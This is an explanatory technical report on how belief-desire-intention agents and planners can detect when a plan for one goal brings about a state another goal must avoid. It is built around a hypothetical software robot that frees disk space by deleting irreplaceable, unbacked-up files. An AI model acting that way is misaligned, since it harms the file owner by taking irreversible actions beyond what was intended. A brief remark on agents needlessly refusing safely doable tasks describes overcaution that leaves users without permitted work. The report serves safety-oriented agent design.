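# Detecting when an agent's plan for one goal brings about a state another goal must avoid

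## How a planning agent represents goals, plans and effects

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that senses its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals. Agents often hold several goals of different kinds at once. An achievement goal is to make some condition true, and the agent drops it once the condition holds. An avoidance goal is to keep some condition from becoming true while the goal is in force. A plan that reaches an achievement goal may bring about the condition that an avoidance goal rules out. This is a case of interference, in which carrying out a plan for one goal violates or blocks another. Work on detecting it comes mainly from research on belief-desire-intention agents (described below), from automated planning, which computes sequences of actions that lead to a goal, and from formal verification, which checks a mathematical model of a system against a stated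 property.

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a hypothetical software robot told to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds, but an inspection then reveals that it deleted irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape. To understand how this could have been caught, we need to know what such a program stores about its goals, its plans and their effects.

### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

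A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent uses its beliefs to choose ready-made plans for its goals. In *BDI Agent Architectures*, de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan trace the model to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who divided practical reasoning into deciding what state of affairs to bring about and deciding how to do it. "Belief", "desire" and "intention" are technical terms here. Beliefs are stored facts, such as "paper.tex is on the disk". Desires, or goals, are states of affairs to achieve. Intentions are commitments to particular goals, and the program represents each one as a stack of partly executed plans.

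The plans come from a plan library, which a programmer writes in advance. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, list the usual parts of a plan:

- a trigger, the event that makes the plan relevant, such as the arrival of a new goal;
- a context, the condition under which the agent may start the plan;
- a body, the actions and subgoals to work through.

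*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) uses the notation φ[α]ψ to mean that α is a reasonable plan for achieving ψ when the agent believes φ. In the paper's example, walking to a place is a reasonable plan for getting there when the distance is short.

The agent then runs a loop, described by de Silva and colleagues. It collects new events, which are observations, new top-level goals and any subgoals from the previous round, and updates its beliefs. For each event, it searches the library for plans whose trigger matches and whose context holds, and selects one. If the event came from outside, the agent starts a new intention with the plan. If the event was a subgoal, the agent puts the plan on top of the intention that the subgoal came from. Finally, the agent executes one step of the topmost plan in one of its intentions.

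This loop can select a plan that conflicts with another goal, for two reasons. First, when several plans fit, many BDI languages choose one arbitrarily or take whichever comes first in the program text. Second, the context condition tests only the current state, not the state after the plan has run, so a plan to delete a large file passes whenever there is a large file.

Many agent platforms also lack a description of the state a goal seeks. In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues call this description the declarative side of a goal, and the set of plans for reaching the state its procedural side. Many platforms kept only the procedural side, for speed, and treated a goal as an event that triggers a plan. In the paper's example, a hungry cat plans to jump to a chair and from there to a table with food on it. Someone moves the chair,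 so the cat goes by way of a shelf, finds food there, and abandons the rest of the plan. Had the person moved the food instead, the cat could have completed its original plan and still been hungry. A program needs the declarative description to tell whether a goal has been achieved, regardless of whether its plan ran to completion. It also needs the description to check whether a plan for one goal interferes with another. The description matters even more for an avoidance goal, because there is usually no plan to run until something threatens to bring about the state the agent must avoid.

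### The goal-plan tree

A plan can include subgoals that other plans in the library achieve, and researchers draw these links as a goal-plan tree. In *Progressing Intention Progression* (Logan, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2017), the root of the tree is a top-level goal, the children of a goal are the plans that could achieve it, and the children of a plan are its steps. An agent pursues the top-level goal by following a path down the tree, choosing one plan for each goal it reaches and completing every step of that plan. In the paper's example, either plan P0 or plan P2 can achieve goal G0. The steps of P0 are action A0 and subgoal G1, and the steps of P2 are actions A3 and A4 and subgoals G2 and G3. Each subgoal has its own plans beneath it.

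*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives a more everyday example of a tree, for an agent whose goal is to get coffee. The agent can go to the kitchen, where the coffee is free but poor and requires a staff card; to the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in; or to a shop, where it has to pay. The kitchen plan contains the subgoal of getting a staff card, which the agent can meet with its own card or someone else's. All of these plans achieve the goal, but only the shop plan spends money. The top-level goal alone does not determine what else will change, so a detection method has to examine the tree below the root.

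Logan and colleagues attach conditions to every goal, plan and action in the tree. Preconditions must hold at the start, and postconditions hold at the end. An in-condition must stay true while the agent carries out the plan or goal. An agent with several top-level goals has several trees and interleaves their steps, so an effect from one tree can destroy a condition that a partly completed path through another relies on. Logan and colleagues point out that a tool can compute the trees from the agent's code before the agent runs. This makes it possible to look for such conflicts at design time.

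### Actions and their effects

None of this allows a prediction unless something records what each action does. That record is the action model. Meneguzzi, Fraga Pereira and Oren (2025), in *Generalised BDI Planning*, use the standard form, which comes from an early planning system called STRIPS. A state S is the set of facts that are true, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. Each action a has a set of preconditions pre(a), a set of facts it makes true, add(a), and a set of facts it makes false, del(a). The agent can perform a in S if every fact in pre(a) is in S, and the new state is

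S′ = (S ∪ add(a)) \ del(a).

The agent predicts the state after an action by putting in the facts that the action adds, then taking out the facts that it deletes. Everything else is assumed to stay the same. This assumption keeps the model short, but it also means that the agent can't predict an effect missing from the action's description. Weld and Etzioni therefore required every action description to list every change explicitly. For example, the description of moving block A from block B to block C must include both "A is no longer on B" and "B is now clear", although a general rule could derive one from the other.

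A program that has an action model can construct plans instead of looking them up. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds. The simplest planner, which Meneguzzi and de Silva (2013) describe in *Planning in BDI agents*, searches forward. It finds the actions whose preconditions hold now, tries one, computes the resulting state and continues from there. When it reaches a dead end, it backs up and tries another. A plan succeeds if the facts in the goal hold at the end, whatever else has changed. A planner whose only goal is low disk use would therefore accept deleting the files as a correct solution, and would probably favor it because the plan is short.

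Designers of BDI languages mostly avoided planners because searching for a new plan took a lot of computation. Choosing from a library of ready-made plans is fast, but when none of them works the agent is stuck, while a planning agent can construct a new one. Meneguzzi and colleagues argue that planning technology has since improved enough to change this trade-off, and that writing libraries by hand burdens the designer. The two kinds of agent also differ in when they settle conflicts. Logan and colleagues contrast BDI agents with planners that break large tasks into smaller ones and do not act until they have a complete, conflict-free plan. A BDI agent concentrates on the next step so that it can respond quickly when the world changes.

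A plan library exists before the agent runs, so a designer can check all of it for interference in advance. However, plan bodies often name actions without recording their effects, so someone has to add them. A planner needs those effects to build plans, so they are already available, but a particular plan cannot be checked until the planner has built it.

### Traces and temporal operators

Goals such as "at some point" and "never" concern a whole run of the program, which no single state can represent. A trace is the sequence of states that an execution passes through. (Some authors record the actions as well, or only the actions.) De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define a logic for traces that come to an end, and Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, write its operators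 as letters. Three of them are enough here:

- **F p** (at some point): p holds in the present state or a later one. *F (disk use below 90%)*: sooner or later there is room on the disk.
- **G p** (always): p holds in the present state and in every later one up to the end of the trace. *G (paper.tex is on the disk)*: the file never leaves the disk.
- **p U q** (until): q holds at some point, and p holds in every state before that point. *(paper.tex is on the disk) U (paper.tex is on tape)*: the file stays on the disk until there is a tape copy.

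The until operator is stricter than the everyday word, because it requires q to become true eventually. If nobody ever makes the tape copy, the last formula is false even though the file stayed on the disk throughout. F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for "not F not p". Fionda and colleagues combine G and F to specify part of a delivery robot's behavior with *G (request → F deliver)*, which requires that a delivery follow every request, at once or later.

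F p becomes true once p holds in one state of the trace, and G p becomes false once p fails in one state. Later states can't reverse either result. De Silva and colleagues treat achievement goals as F conditions and maintenance goals as G conditions. A maintenance goal is a goal to keep a condition true over a period by preventing its loss or restoring it. An avoidance goal looks like G with a "not" inside, and the next section gives its exact meaning.

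The logic can also describe actions. De Giacomo and Vardi turn an action model into formulas such as "always, if the next action is A, then A's precondition holds now", add a description of the initial state, and require that the goal hold at some point. A plan exists exactly when some trace satisfies all the formulas.

### The disk-cleaning example

The following sections use an example adapted from Weld and Etzioni's software robot. A disk is 95% full and holds a large file, paper.tex, which has no copy on tape. The agent has an achievement goal, *F (disk use below 90%)*, and an avoidance goal, never to lose a file that has no backup. Weld and Etzioni's safe condition is that each file is either on tape or still on the disk. For paper.tex, the avoidance goal is therefore *G (paper.tex is on tape or on the disk)*.

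The plan library has three plans for the disk-space goal. Suppose the contexts of all three hold, and the file is large enough for any of them to free the necessary space.

| Plan | Steps | Becomes true | Becomes false | Disk use below 90%? | File lost without backup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | delete paper.tex | disk use below 90% | paper.tex on disk | yes | yes |
| Archive-then-delete | copy paper.tex to tape; delete paper.tex | paper.tex on tape; disk use below 90% | paper.tex on disk | yes | no |
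| Compress | compress paper.tex | paper.tex compressed; disk use below 90% | nothing relevant | yes | no |

Delete produces a trace of two states. In the first, the file is on the disk and the disk is too full. In the second, disk use is below 90% and the file is neither on the disk nor on tape. The second state satisfies the achievement goal but violates the avoidance goal. Archive-then-delete passes through an extra state in which the file is in both places, and the file is always in at least one of them. Compress leaves a smaller version of the file on the disk, which the agent can uncompress later.

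A BDI agent of the kind described above could easily choose Delete. The trigger matches, the context holds, and many interpreters would select that plan if the programmer wrote it first. After a single action, the agent would observe that disk use had fallen below 90% and drop the goal as achieved. But if the agent has an action model, it already has the two facts it needs to foresee the loss, that deleting paper.tex removes it from the disk and that there is no copy on tape. The rest of this report considers how the agent or its designer could combine those facts in time and, if they did not, how an investigator could later explain why the agent chose Delete.

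## What an avoidance goal requires

Avoiding x means keeping x from ever becoming true while the goal is in force. In temporal notation this is G not-x, which means that x is false now and in every later state. Achieving not-x is F not-x, which requires only that x be false now or in some later state. The English sentence "make sure the file isn't lost" can express either goal, and a programmer whose language offers only achievement goals may well store the avoidance goal as an achievement goal.

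Requirements engineers, who work out what a system must do before anyone builds it, have separate names for the two. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, Van Lamsweerde calls F not-x a "cease" goal and G not-x an "avoid" goal. Cease goals, like achievement goals, generate behavior, while avoid goals restrict it.

A few short traces show the difference. Let x be "paper.tex is lost", meaning the file is neither on the disk nor on tape.

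| Trace | What happens | F not-x | G not-x |
|---|---|---|---|
| not-x, not-x, not-x | the agent copies the file to tape, then deletes it | true | true |
| not-x, x, x | the agent deletes the only copy | true | false |
| not-x, x, not-x | the agent deletes the file, and a user puts back a copy from a laptop | true | false |
| x, x, not-x | the file was already gone, and a user puts back a copy | true | false |
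| x, x, x | the file was already gone and stays gone | false | false |

F not-x is true even when the agent destroys the only copy, because the file was safe in the first state.

A running agent that treats an avoidance goal as an achievement goal can discard it, which is worse than a wrong verdict on a trace. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) gives rules for when an agent activates, suspends and drops each type of goal. Under these rules, an agent drops an achievement goal as soon as it believes that the goal's success or failure condition is true. An agent that stores "paper.tex is not lost" as something to achieve will therefore drop the goal on activating it, before it starts cleaning the disk, because the file is not yet lost. A program that then compared the cleaning plan with the agent's remaining goals would find no conflict.

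Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, describe the same test in the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), an early and influential BDI system, and point out that it does not work for maintenance goals. PRS can also lose an avoidance goal because it ends a goal when it has no more plans to run for it, and an avoidance goal usually has no plan at all. Braubach and Pokahr propose letting some goals stay active without a plan, so that the agent still weighs them when it decides what else to pursue.

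Now suppose that x is "anyone can read salaries.txt" and is already true. A goal to achieve not-x allows any plan that ends with no unauthorized person able to read the file. The agent could change the file's permissions, but it could also delete the file. Once the plan has worked, the agent drops the goal, and another plan can expose a new copy an hour later. An avoidance goal also covers only x, but it gives the agent no reason to act while x is false and nothing threatens to make it true.

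### Avoidance among the types of goal

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues sort goals by what they refer to. Some, such as a goal to carry out a procedure, refer to actions. Others, such as achievement goals and query goals (goals to find out whether something is true), refer to a single state. Maintenance goals refer to many states, and so do avoidance goals, since avoiding x is the same as maintaining not-x.

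Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define a goal in general as a preferred course of events that the agent "has chosen to put effort into bringing about". Braubach and Pokahr object that this doesn't suit avoidance goals, for which doing nothing may be better than any available action. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because van Riemsdijk and colleagues also note that an agent with a maintenance goal may have to refrain from certain actions. An avoidance goal must influence the agent's choices, even if it never leads to an action of its own.

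However, a single type of maintenance goal is too coarse, because people often want to rule something out only for a time. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) distinguishes five patterns, written here with not-x as the condition to maintain. The travel and meeting examples come from that paper.

| When x must stay false | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
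| throughout | G not-x | never lose paper.tex |
| from the start until t | not-x U t | book no travel until someone approves the budget |
| from s to the end | F (s and G not-x) | submit the paper, and never alter the file after that |
| from s until t, once | F (s and (not-x U t)) | schedule a meeting, and keep the participants available until it takes place |
| from s until t, every time | G (s → (not-x U t)) | whenever the money runs out, book no travel until someone approves a new budget |

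The formulas that begin with F also require the agent to bring s about, while the last one allows s without requiring it. "Until" requires its end point to occur, so an agent that waits forever for a budget fails even if it never books a trip. If the intention is only to forbid early booking, the right formula is "G not-x, or not-x U t".

Dastani and colleagues translate each pattern into two basic goals that agent languages already offer, one to achieve a condition and one to maintain it until a deadline. They prove that the agent's behavior satisfies the original formula, assuming that a basic maintenance goal never fails once adopted. They consider this assumption realistic because other researchers had proposed ways for an agent to look ahead and avoid violations. The translation therefore specifies what the agent must protect and when, but preventing violations depends entirely on the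 lookahead, which a later section covers.

### Repairing a violation and preventing one

A maintenance goal is either proactive, where the agent anticipates a violation and avoids it, or reactive, where the agent waits for the condition to fail and then restores it. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write the reactive kind as G (not-p → F p), where p is the condition to maintain. For a state x that the agent must avoid, this becomes G (x → F not-x), meaning that whenever x is true, it is false again later.

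A reactive goal to keep p true is easy to program because the agent needs only its current beliefs. It suspends the goal while it believes p and activates it when it believes not-p. Preventing p from becoming false requires what van Riemsdijk and colleagues call advanced reasoning mechanisms, which their rules do not easily represent.

But on a trace that ends, the reactive formula only requires x to be false in the last state. If x is true in the last state, no later state can correct it, so the formula is false. If x is false in the last state, every earlier occurrence of x has a not-x after it, so the formula is true. An agent could therefore expose salaries.txt repeatedly and still satisfy the formula by closing the file before stopping. And if nobody can undo x, as with the loss of the only copy of paper.tex, the goal becomes active only when it is too late to achieve it.

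PRS offers two constructs that attach a condition to the pursuit of another goal, and de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *An Operational Semantics for a Fragment of PRS*, give formal rules for both:

- Under a *passive preserve*, the agent pursues the goal while monitoring the condition, and aborts if the condition fails.
- Under an *active preserve*, the agent suspends the pursuit when the condition fails and adopts a new goal to restore it. If the condition is restored, the agent resumes. If the recovery attempt fails, it aborts. If the recovery plan finishes and the condition is still false, it suspends the pursuit again.

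Both constructs test the condition against the agent's current beliefs. In the disk example, the agent would delete paper.tex, observe the loss, and only then abort or try to recover the file. De Silva and colleagues say that their rules cannot predict a violation. After the first loss, a passive preserve could still stop a plan to delete a hundred files, and an active preserve suits a condition that the agent can readily restore, such as a robot's battery level. But neither construct outlasts the goal that the programmer attached it to, so neither can serve as a lasting avoidance goal.

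### Reaching y without x

An agent is often instructed to achieve y without x. The natural formula for this is not-x U y. In *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*, Yao, Alechina and Logan use it for a Mars rover that must reach a map location without falling into a hole. The condition that must stay true, which they call an invariant, has no plan of its own. It restricts which other plans the agent chooses and how it executes them.

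But the until operator forbids x only before the state in which y first holds, not in that state itself. If y is "disk use below 90%" and x is "paper.tex is lost", the Delete plan makes both true with one action. The file was safe in the only earlier state, the initial one, so the formula is true and Delete counts as freeing the disk without losing the file.

The designer can fix this by writing not-x U (y and not-x), which rejects Delete. But even this formula stops constraining the agent once it reaches y, so after archiving the file and freeing the disk, the agent could wipe the tape. To protect the file permanently, the designer has to combine the achievement goal F y with a separate avoidance goal, G not-x. Yao and colleagues use this form for an agent that must recharge its battery at some point and never let it run empty.

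### Harm relative to the starting state

Weld and Etzioni, who supplied the disk-cleaning robot example, define two constraints that differ from all of these because they compare the world with its state before the agent acted. Each protects a condition C, which may contain a variable. In "f is on tape or f is on the disk", for example, f can be any file.

Let W₀ be the initial state and W₁, …, Wₙ the states after each of the plan's n actions. Let Cθ be C with particular things filled in for its variables, such as paper.tex for f. The plan satisfies **dont-disturb(C)** if, for every θ and every j from 1 to n,

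if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wⱼ.

Every file that was safe at the start has to be safe after every action. If C holds of everything at the start, this requirement is the same as G C over the course of the plan. The two differ when C already fails for something at the start. In Weld and Etzioni's example, C requires that outsiders be unable to read any of a user's files, but one file is already readable. The agent must not expose any others, but it doesn't have to fix that one. G C, however, is false from the first state, whatever the agent does.

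One advantage of this definition is that dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies any set of them. For ordinary constraints on behavior, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a set is consistent. A drawback is that the baseline never changes. If the agent closes the readable file halfway through its plan and then opens it again, the definition permits this because the file was readable in W₀, though the file's owner might object.

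The second constraint concerns only the final state. A plan satisfies **restore(C)** with respect to a goal g if, for every θ,

if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wₙ, or g logically implies that Cθ is false.

Weld and Etzioni use this for tidiness. An agent may decompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards. The formula makes an exception for goals that logically imply an untidy state, such as a request for a decompressed file. Their motivating case is broader than this exception. In it, the agent can carry out a command only by leaving a file decompressed, and the command takes priority. If such a command doesn't logically imply that the file stays decompressed, the plan would violate the formula as written.

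### Four hard cases

These definitions differ in how they treat four situations: x is already true, x will happen whatever the agent does, someone else causes x, and x is briefly true before the agent makes it false again. The table combines the second and third because the formulas refer only to states, not to who changed them. In the last two columns, x is false at the start.

| Definition | x already true at the start | x comes from outside | x true briefly, then repaired |
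|---|---|---|---|
| G not-x | fails | fails | fails |
| F not-x | holds if x ever ends | holds | holds |
| G (x → F not-x) | holds if x is false at the end | holds if x is false at the end | holds |
| not-x U y | fails unless y is already true | fails if x comes before y | fails if x comes before y |
| dont-disturb(not-x) | no requirement | outside its assumptions | fails |
| restore(not-x) | no requirement | outside its assumptions | holds |

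When x is already true, every plan violates G not-x, so the goal can't help the agent choose. Dastani and colleagues have the agent suspend the goal, achieve not-x, and maintain it from then on. This policy is sensible, but it changes the goal to F (G not-x). Requiring the agent to achieve not-x also brings back the problem with salaries.txt, where deleting the file was one way to succeed. If the agent shouldn't clean up an existing x, dont-disturb is the better reading.

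An avoidance goal is harder to handle when the state it must avoid is inevitable. Suppose the disk is certain to fail tonight and paper.tex cannot be copied. G not-x is now false on every possible trace. According to Dastani and colleagues, researchers commonly want an agent to drop a goal when it becomes impossible. This saves wasted effort on an achievement goal, but it removes the protection of an avoidance goal too early. The agent is free to delete the file this afternoon, although its owner could have used it until the evening. A better goal would be "paper.tex is not lost, until the disk fails". The until operator suits this case because it is lenient about the final state.

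If someone else may cause x, we have to check whether the agent can prevent it. In the logic Yadav and Sardina use, the formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G not-x is true if the agent has a strategy that keeps x false no matter how everyone else acts. They add a version restricted to behavior that the agent's plan library and goals allow. When the agent can't guarantee avoiding x, a designer can use both versions to tell whether nothing it could physically do would be enough, or whether something would be enough but the agent lacks the plans for it.

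Van Lamsweerde's *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* lists reasons why an agent cannot realize a goal, including that it cannot control a variable or cannot monitor it. The designer can then assign the goal to another agent. If that agent is a person or device outside the software, van Lamsweerde calls the goal an expectation, and the software cannot enforce it. Or the designer can narrow the goal to something the agent controls, for example by changing "paper.tex is never lost" to "the agent never deletes the last copy".

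Weld and Etzioni get the narrow reading by assuming that the agent is the only cause of change. They also consider adding an argument that specifies whose actions a constraint covers: the agent's own, a particular person's, or everyone's. An agent with the broadest version would try to stop anybody from causing harm. They foresee that it might tidy away work in progress because it doesn't know what other people are trying to do. It might also neglect its tasks to watch for dangers, and users would probably find it extremely annoying. The narrow reading is the practical one for most software agents, and the one that matters for detecting whether the agent's own plan does harm.

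For a momentary violation, the right definition depends on whether the damage outlasts x. Leaving a mail file decompressed for a minute does no harm, so restore is enough. If salaries.txt is public for a minute, somebody may copy it, and making the file private again doesn't undo that. Whether a plan violates G not-x can also depend on how finely the action model divides the work. Weld and Etzioni treat each action as indivisible. If "move the file to another disk" is a single action, the trace contains no state in between. If the model splits it into erasing the file and writing it again from memory, there is a state with no copy on any disk, and G not-x fails.

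### Constraint or cost

This doesn't settle how much an avoidance goal should count when the agent can't reach its other goals without violating it. Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the user's orders and restore below them. Under this ranking, an agent told to free disk space should refuse if the only way to do so is to delete valuable files.

They argue for a hard constraint partly because they consider some conditions too hazardous for an agent ever to cause, and partly because it can reduce computation. The main alternative is a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are. An agent with a utility function looks for the best plan, and in the worst case it has to examine every plan to find it. With constraints, it can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and satisfies them. They concede that constraints can express less than a utility function.

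Yao and colleagues attach a utility to each goal, and the agent tries to produce the trace with the highest total utility. An avoidance goal with a moderate penalty works as a preference. In the rover example, the penalty for falling into a hole is minus infinity, which makes avoiding the hole a hard constraint.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that freeing the disk adds 10 to a plan's score, losing paper.tex subtracts 6, and copying it to tape subtracts 1. Ignoring Compress, Archive-then-delete scores 9, Delete scores 4, and doing nothing scores 0. An agent that weighs harms against benefits archives the file, as it would under a hard constraint. If the tape drive breaks, Delete has the highest remaining score, so that agent deletes the file, while one with a hard constraint leaves the disk full. The two approaches disagree only when no plan achieves the goal without the harm, or when avoiding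 the harm lowers the score more than the harm would.

The case for finite penalties over hard constraints is strongest where harm is a matter of degree. Weld and Etzioni accept that some tasks legitimately use things up, as making an omelet uses up eggs, so the amount consumed matters. They consider telling the agent to use as little as possible, but this may force it to examine every plan, and they leave trade-offs as an open problem. Uncertainty also makes hard constraints difficult to use. If every plan carries some risk of x and the penalty for x is infinite, every plan has an expected value of minus infinity, so the agent has no basis for preferring a one-in-a-million risk to an even chance.

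However, someone has to choose the numbers, and an agent will act on a bad choice. If the paper was worth 60, the agent has lost it because the penalty was set at 6. Rewards also add up, so ten minor goals that would each benefit from the same deletion can together outweigh a penalty that none of them could outweigh alone.

Under Yao and colleagues' method of assigning utility, the agent receives the utility of "always not-x" once, at the end of a trace on which x never occurred. After the first violation, the agent can no longer receive that utility and drops the goal, so a second violation doesn't reduce the agent's utility any further. If one goal covers all the files on a disk, an agent that has lost one file has no reason to spare the rest. The designer can prevent this by giving each file its own goal. Weld and Etzioni's definition in effect does the same, since it applies to each file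 separately.

A designer can treat some avoidance goals as constraints and others as costs. Van Lamsweerde describes priorities that mark some goals as mandatory and others as optional to varying degrees, and Weld and Etzioni's ranking of safety above orders and orders above tidiness is a simple scheme of this kind. It seems reasonable to use constraints for irreversible losses and costs for mess that can be cleaned up, although the designer then has to sort the two in advance. The choice also affects what the agent must detect. A constraint only requires knowing whether a plan would bring about x, while a cost also requires knowing how likely and how bad x would be, and how the alternatives compare.

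## What counts as interference between two goals

Two goals can be logically consistent even though a plan for one violates the other. In the disk example, the plan Archive-then-delete satisfies both goals, so a program that compared only the goals' formulas would report no conflict. But the plan Delete satisfies the achievement goal and violates the avoidance goal.

Researchers have used "conflict" for several relations between goals. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) lists some of them. Two goals may conflict because achieving them requires incompatible actions, because the beliefs that support them contradict each other, because time or money is short, or because no plan can satisfy both. The disk goals don't conflict under the last definition, but the agent can still lose the file, so a definition of interference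 has to cover individual plans as well as pairs of goals.

### Three levels and their remedies

Interference can occur at three levels, and each has its own remedy:

- *Plan level*: the chosen plan violates the avoidance goal, but another available plan for the same achievement goal does not. The agent should choose the other plan.
- *Ordering level*: the agent has two plans to carry out, and one ordering of their steps violates the avoidance goal while another does not. The agent should reorder the steps.
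- *Goal level*: every available plan for the achievement goal violates the avoidance goal, in every order. Someone has to give up or revise a goal.

The disk example passes through all three levels of interference as the agent loses plans. At the start, the agent can choose Delete, Archive-then-delete or Compress. If it has chosen Delete, the interference is at the plan level, and switching to either of the other plans removes it. If the compression program is missing, the interference is still at the plan level, but Archive-then-delete is the only safe choice left.

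Suppose we also remove Archive-then-delete but give the agent another achievement goal, to have paper.tex on tape by tonight. Its plan for this goal, Backup, copies the file to tape. Delete is now the only plan that frees the disk, and the agent can run it safely after Backup. If it runs Delete first, it loses the file, and Backup can't start because there is no file to copy. If the tape drive is broken, Delete is the only plan left, and the agent can't free the disk without losing the file.

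| Plans left | Safe way to free the disk | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, Archive-then-delete, Compress | Archive-then-delete or Compress | plan |
| Delete, Archive-then-delete | Archive-then-delete | plan |
| Delete, and Backup for another goal | Backup, then Delete | ordering |
| Delete | none | goal |

In the last row, the agent can leave the disk full, or the owner can accept losing the file. The owner could also revise the disk-space goal so that the agent waits until someone repairs the tape drive.

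Whether a conflict is goal-level depends on which plans count as available. After Archive-then-delete was removed from the library, the agent could still perform both of the plan's actions, so a planner could have rebuilt it. When an agent with a fixed library appears to have a goal-level conflict, the library may therefore just be missing a plan. A designer should rule this out before giving up a goal.

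The levels also take different amounts of work to establish. To show that one plan does harm, a program needs to compute only the states that the plan passes through. The number of possible orderings grows quickly with plan length, and there are already 252 ways to interleave two plans of five steps each. A goal-level conflict is a claim about every plan, so one safe plan disproves it, but proving it can require searching everything the agent could do.

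An agent that mistakes a plan-level problem for a goal-level conflict refuses a task it could have done safely. If it instead mistakes a goal-level conflict for an ordering problem, it waits indefinitely, because no ordering makes the task safe.

### Contradictory goals and declared conflicts

BDI agents are based on Bratman's philosophy. As van Riemsdijk explains in *Cognitive Agent Programming* (2006), Bratman held that an agent may have conflicting desires but chooses a subset that do not conflict as its intentions. Those intentions then restrict which new ones it may adopt.

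*Goals in Conflict* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Meyer, 2009) considers what it means for an agent program to contain conflicting goals. A chapter of the same name in van Riemsdijk's thesis draws on default logic, in which clashing rules can lead to several alternative sets of conclusions, each consistent in itself. A program can hold both "paper.tex is on the disk" and "paper.tex is not on the disk" as goals without deriving a contradiction, by putting them in different sets.

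Logic of this kind finds contradictions between the states that goals describe, but the programmer still has to work out what the plans do. "Disk use is below 90%" doesn't contradict "paper.tex is on tape or on the disk", so the same set can contain both goals, and the agent gets no warning that using Delete to free space could violate the second. Achievement goals that describe contradictory states don't always conflict, either, because an agent can achieve them at different times, for example by opening a file now and closing it later.

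Khan and Lespérance, in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language (Extended Version)*, identify the same gap in BDI languages that specify goals as states to achieve. An agent written in these languages selects a plan without considering its other current intentions, so the plan may be inconsistent with them. Khan and Lespérance propose a logical framework that keeps an agent's goals and adopted plans consistent with each other.

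A simpler approach is to have the programmer declare the conflicts. Pokahr, Braubach and Lamersdorf's Easy Deliberation strategy, presented in *A Goal Deliberation Strategy for BDI Agent Systems*, provides two kinds of declaration. An inhibition link from one goal to another means that the agent must not pursue the second while pursuing the first. A cardinality limits how many goals of one type the agent may pursue at once.

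When a goal becomes a candidate, the agent activates it if no active goal inhibits it and the cardinality allows another active goal. It then deactivates any goals that the new one inhibits. When a goal ends, the agent reconsiders the goals that the ended goal kept inactive. The inhibition links must not form a cycle, because the agent could then deliberate forever.

The paper's example is a cleaning robot. Its goal of keeping the battery charged inhibits all its other goals, and cleaning up a known piece of waste inhibits looking for more. Inhibition can also be conditional, so that cleaning up a nearby piece of waste inhibits cleaning up one farther away.

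This takes little computing time. In an artificial benchmark in which the agent did no real work, deliberating about 500 goals took less than 100 milliseconds, although the time grew with the square of the number of goals. A simulated robot that started with 100 pieces of waste to clean up spent at most 14% of its time deliberating.

The method takes little computation partly because the agent never examines its plans. Pokahr and colleagues acknowledge that the agent therefore can't detect conflicts between plans. Each link also relates only two goals, so a programmer can't specify that two goals together matter more than a third.

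In the disk example, declaring an inhibition link from the avoidance goal to the disk-space goal would prevent Delete, but it would also prevent Archive-then-delete and Compress. Because the avoidance goal never ends, the agent would never free the disk. The programmer could make the link apply only while paper.tex has no tape copy. The agent would then postpone the disk-space goal until after Backup, which solves the ordering problem but delays Compress unnecessarily. Inhibition links work best when the programmer knows that two goals conflict however the agent pursues them, as when a robot can't recharge and clean at the same time.

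### Winikoff's test for interference

Winikoff's *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions (Extended Abstract)* (2011) reports that agent platforms such as Jason, JACK and 2APL did not check for interactions between goals. Winikoff's *An Integrated Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* gives a test that a BDI agent could apply while it runs. The programmer attaches requirements to each plan, including the resources it uses and its in-conditions, which must stay true while the agent carries out the plan. The agent combines these requirements up the goal-plan tree, which the next section describes.

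An active goal g *interferes* if there are another active goal g′, an in-condition c of g′, and an action a that g may perform next, such that

eff(a) → not-c.

eff(a) is the statement that everything a adds is true and everything a deletes is false. If g interferes, the agent suspends g and reactivates it once the interference has passed.

In Winikoff's example, a Mars rover has two experiments to do at location A and one at location B. Once the rover is at A, the plan for the first experiment has the in-condition "the rover is at A". The next action for the experiment at B is to drive there, which would make that condition false. The agent therefore suspends the goal of doing the experiment at B until the rover finishes sampling at A. A separate rule gives priority to goals that the rover can pursue where it is, so it does both experiments at A before it leaves.

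This is interference at the ordering level, and suspending a goal is the right remedy. The framework handles resources similarly. If the active goals together need more fuel than the rover has, the agent either suspends enough of them that the fuel covers the rest or runs a plan to refuel.

The test works less well for the disk. Suppose the programmer gives the avoidance goal the in-condition "paper.tex is on tape or on the disk". The effect of the delete action is "paper.tex is not on the disk", which doesn't by itself imply that the file is in neither place. The formula is therefore false, and the agent deletes the file. The agent believes that there is no tape copy, but the test uses only the action's effects. A better test would compute the whole state after the action and check the in-condition there. The programmer could instead use the stricter in-condition "paper.tex is on the disk",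 but then the agent would also object to the last step of Archive-then-delete.

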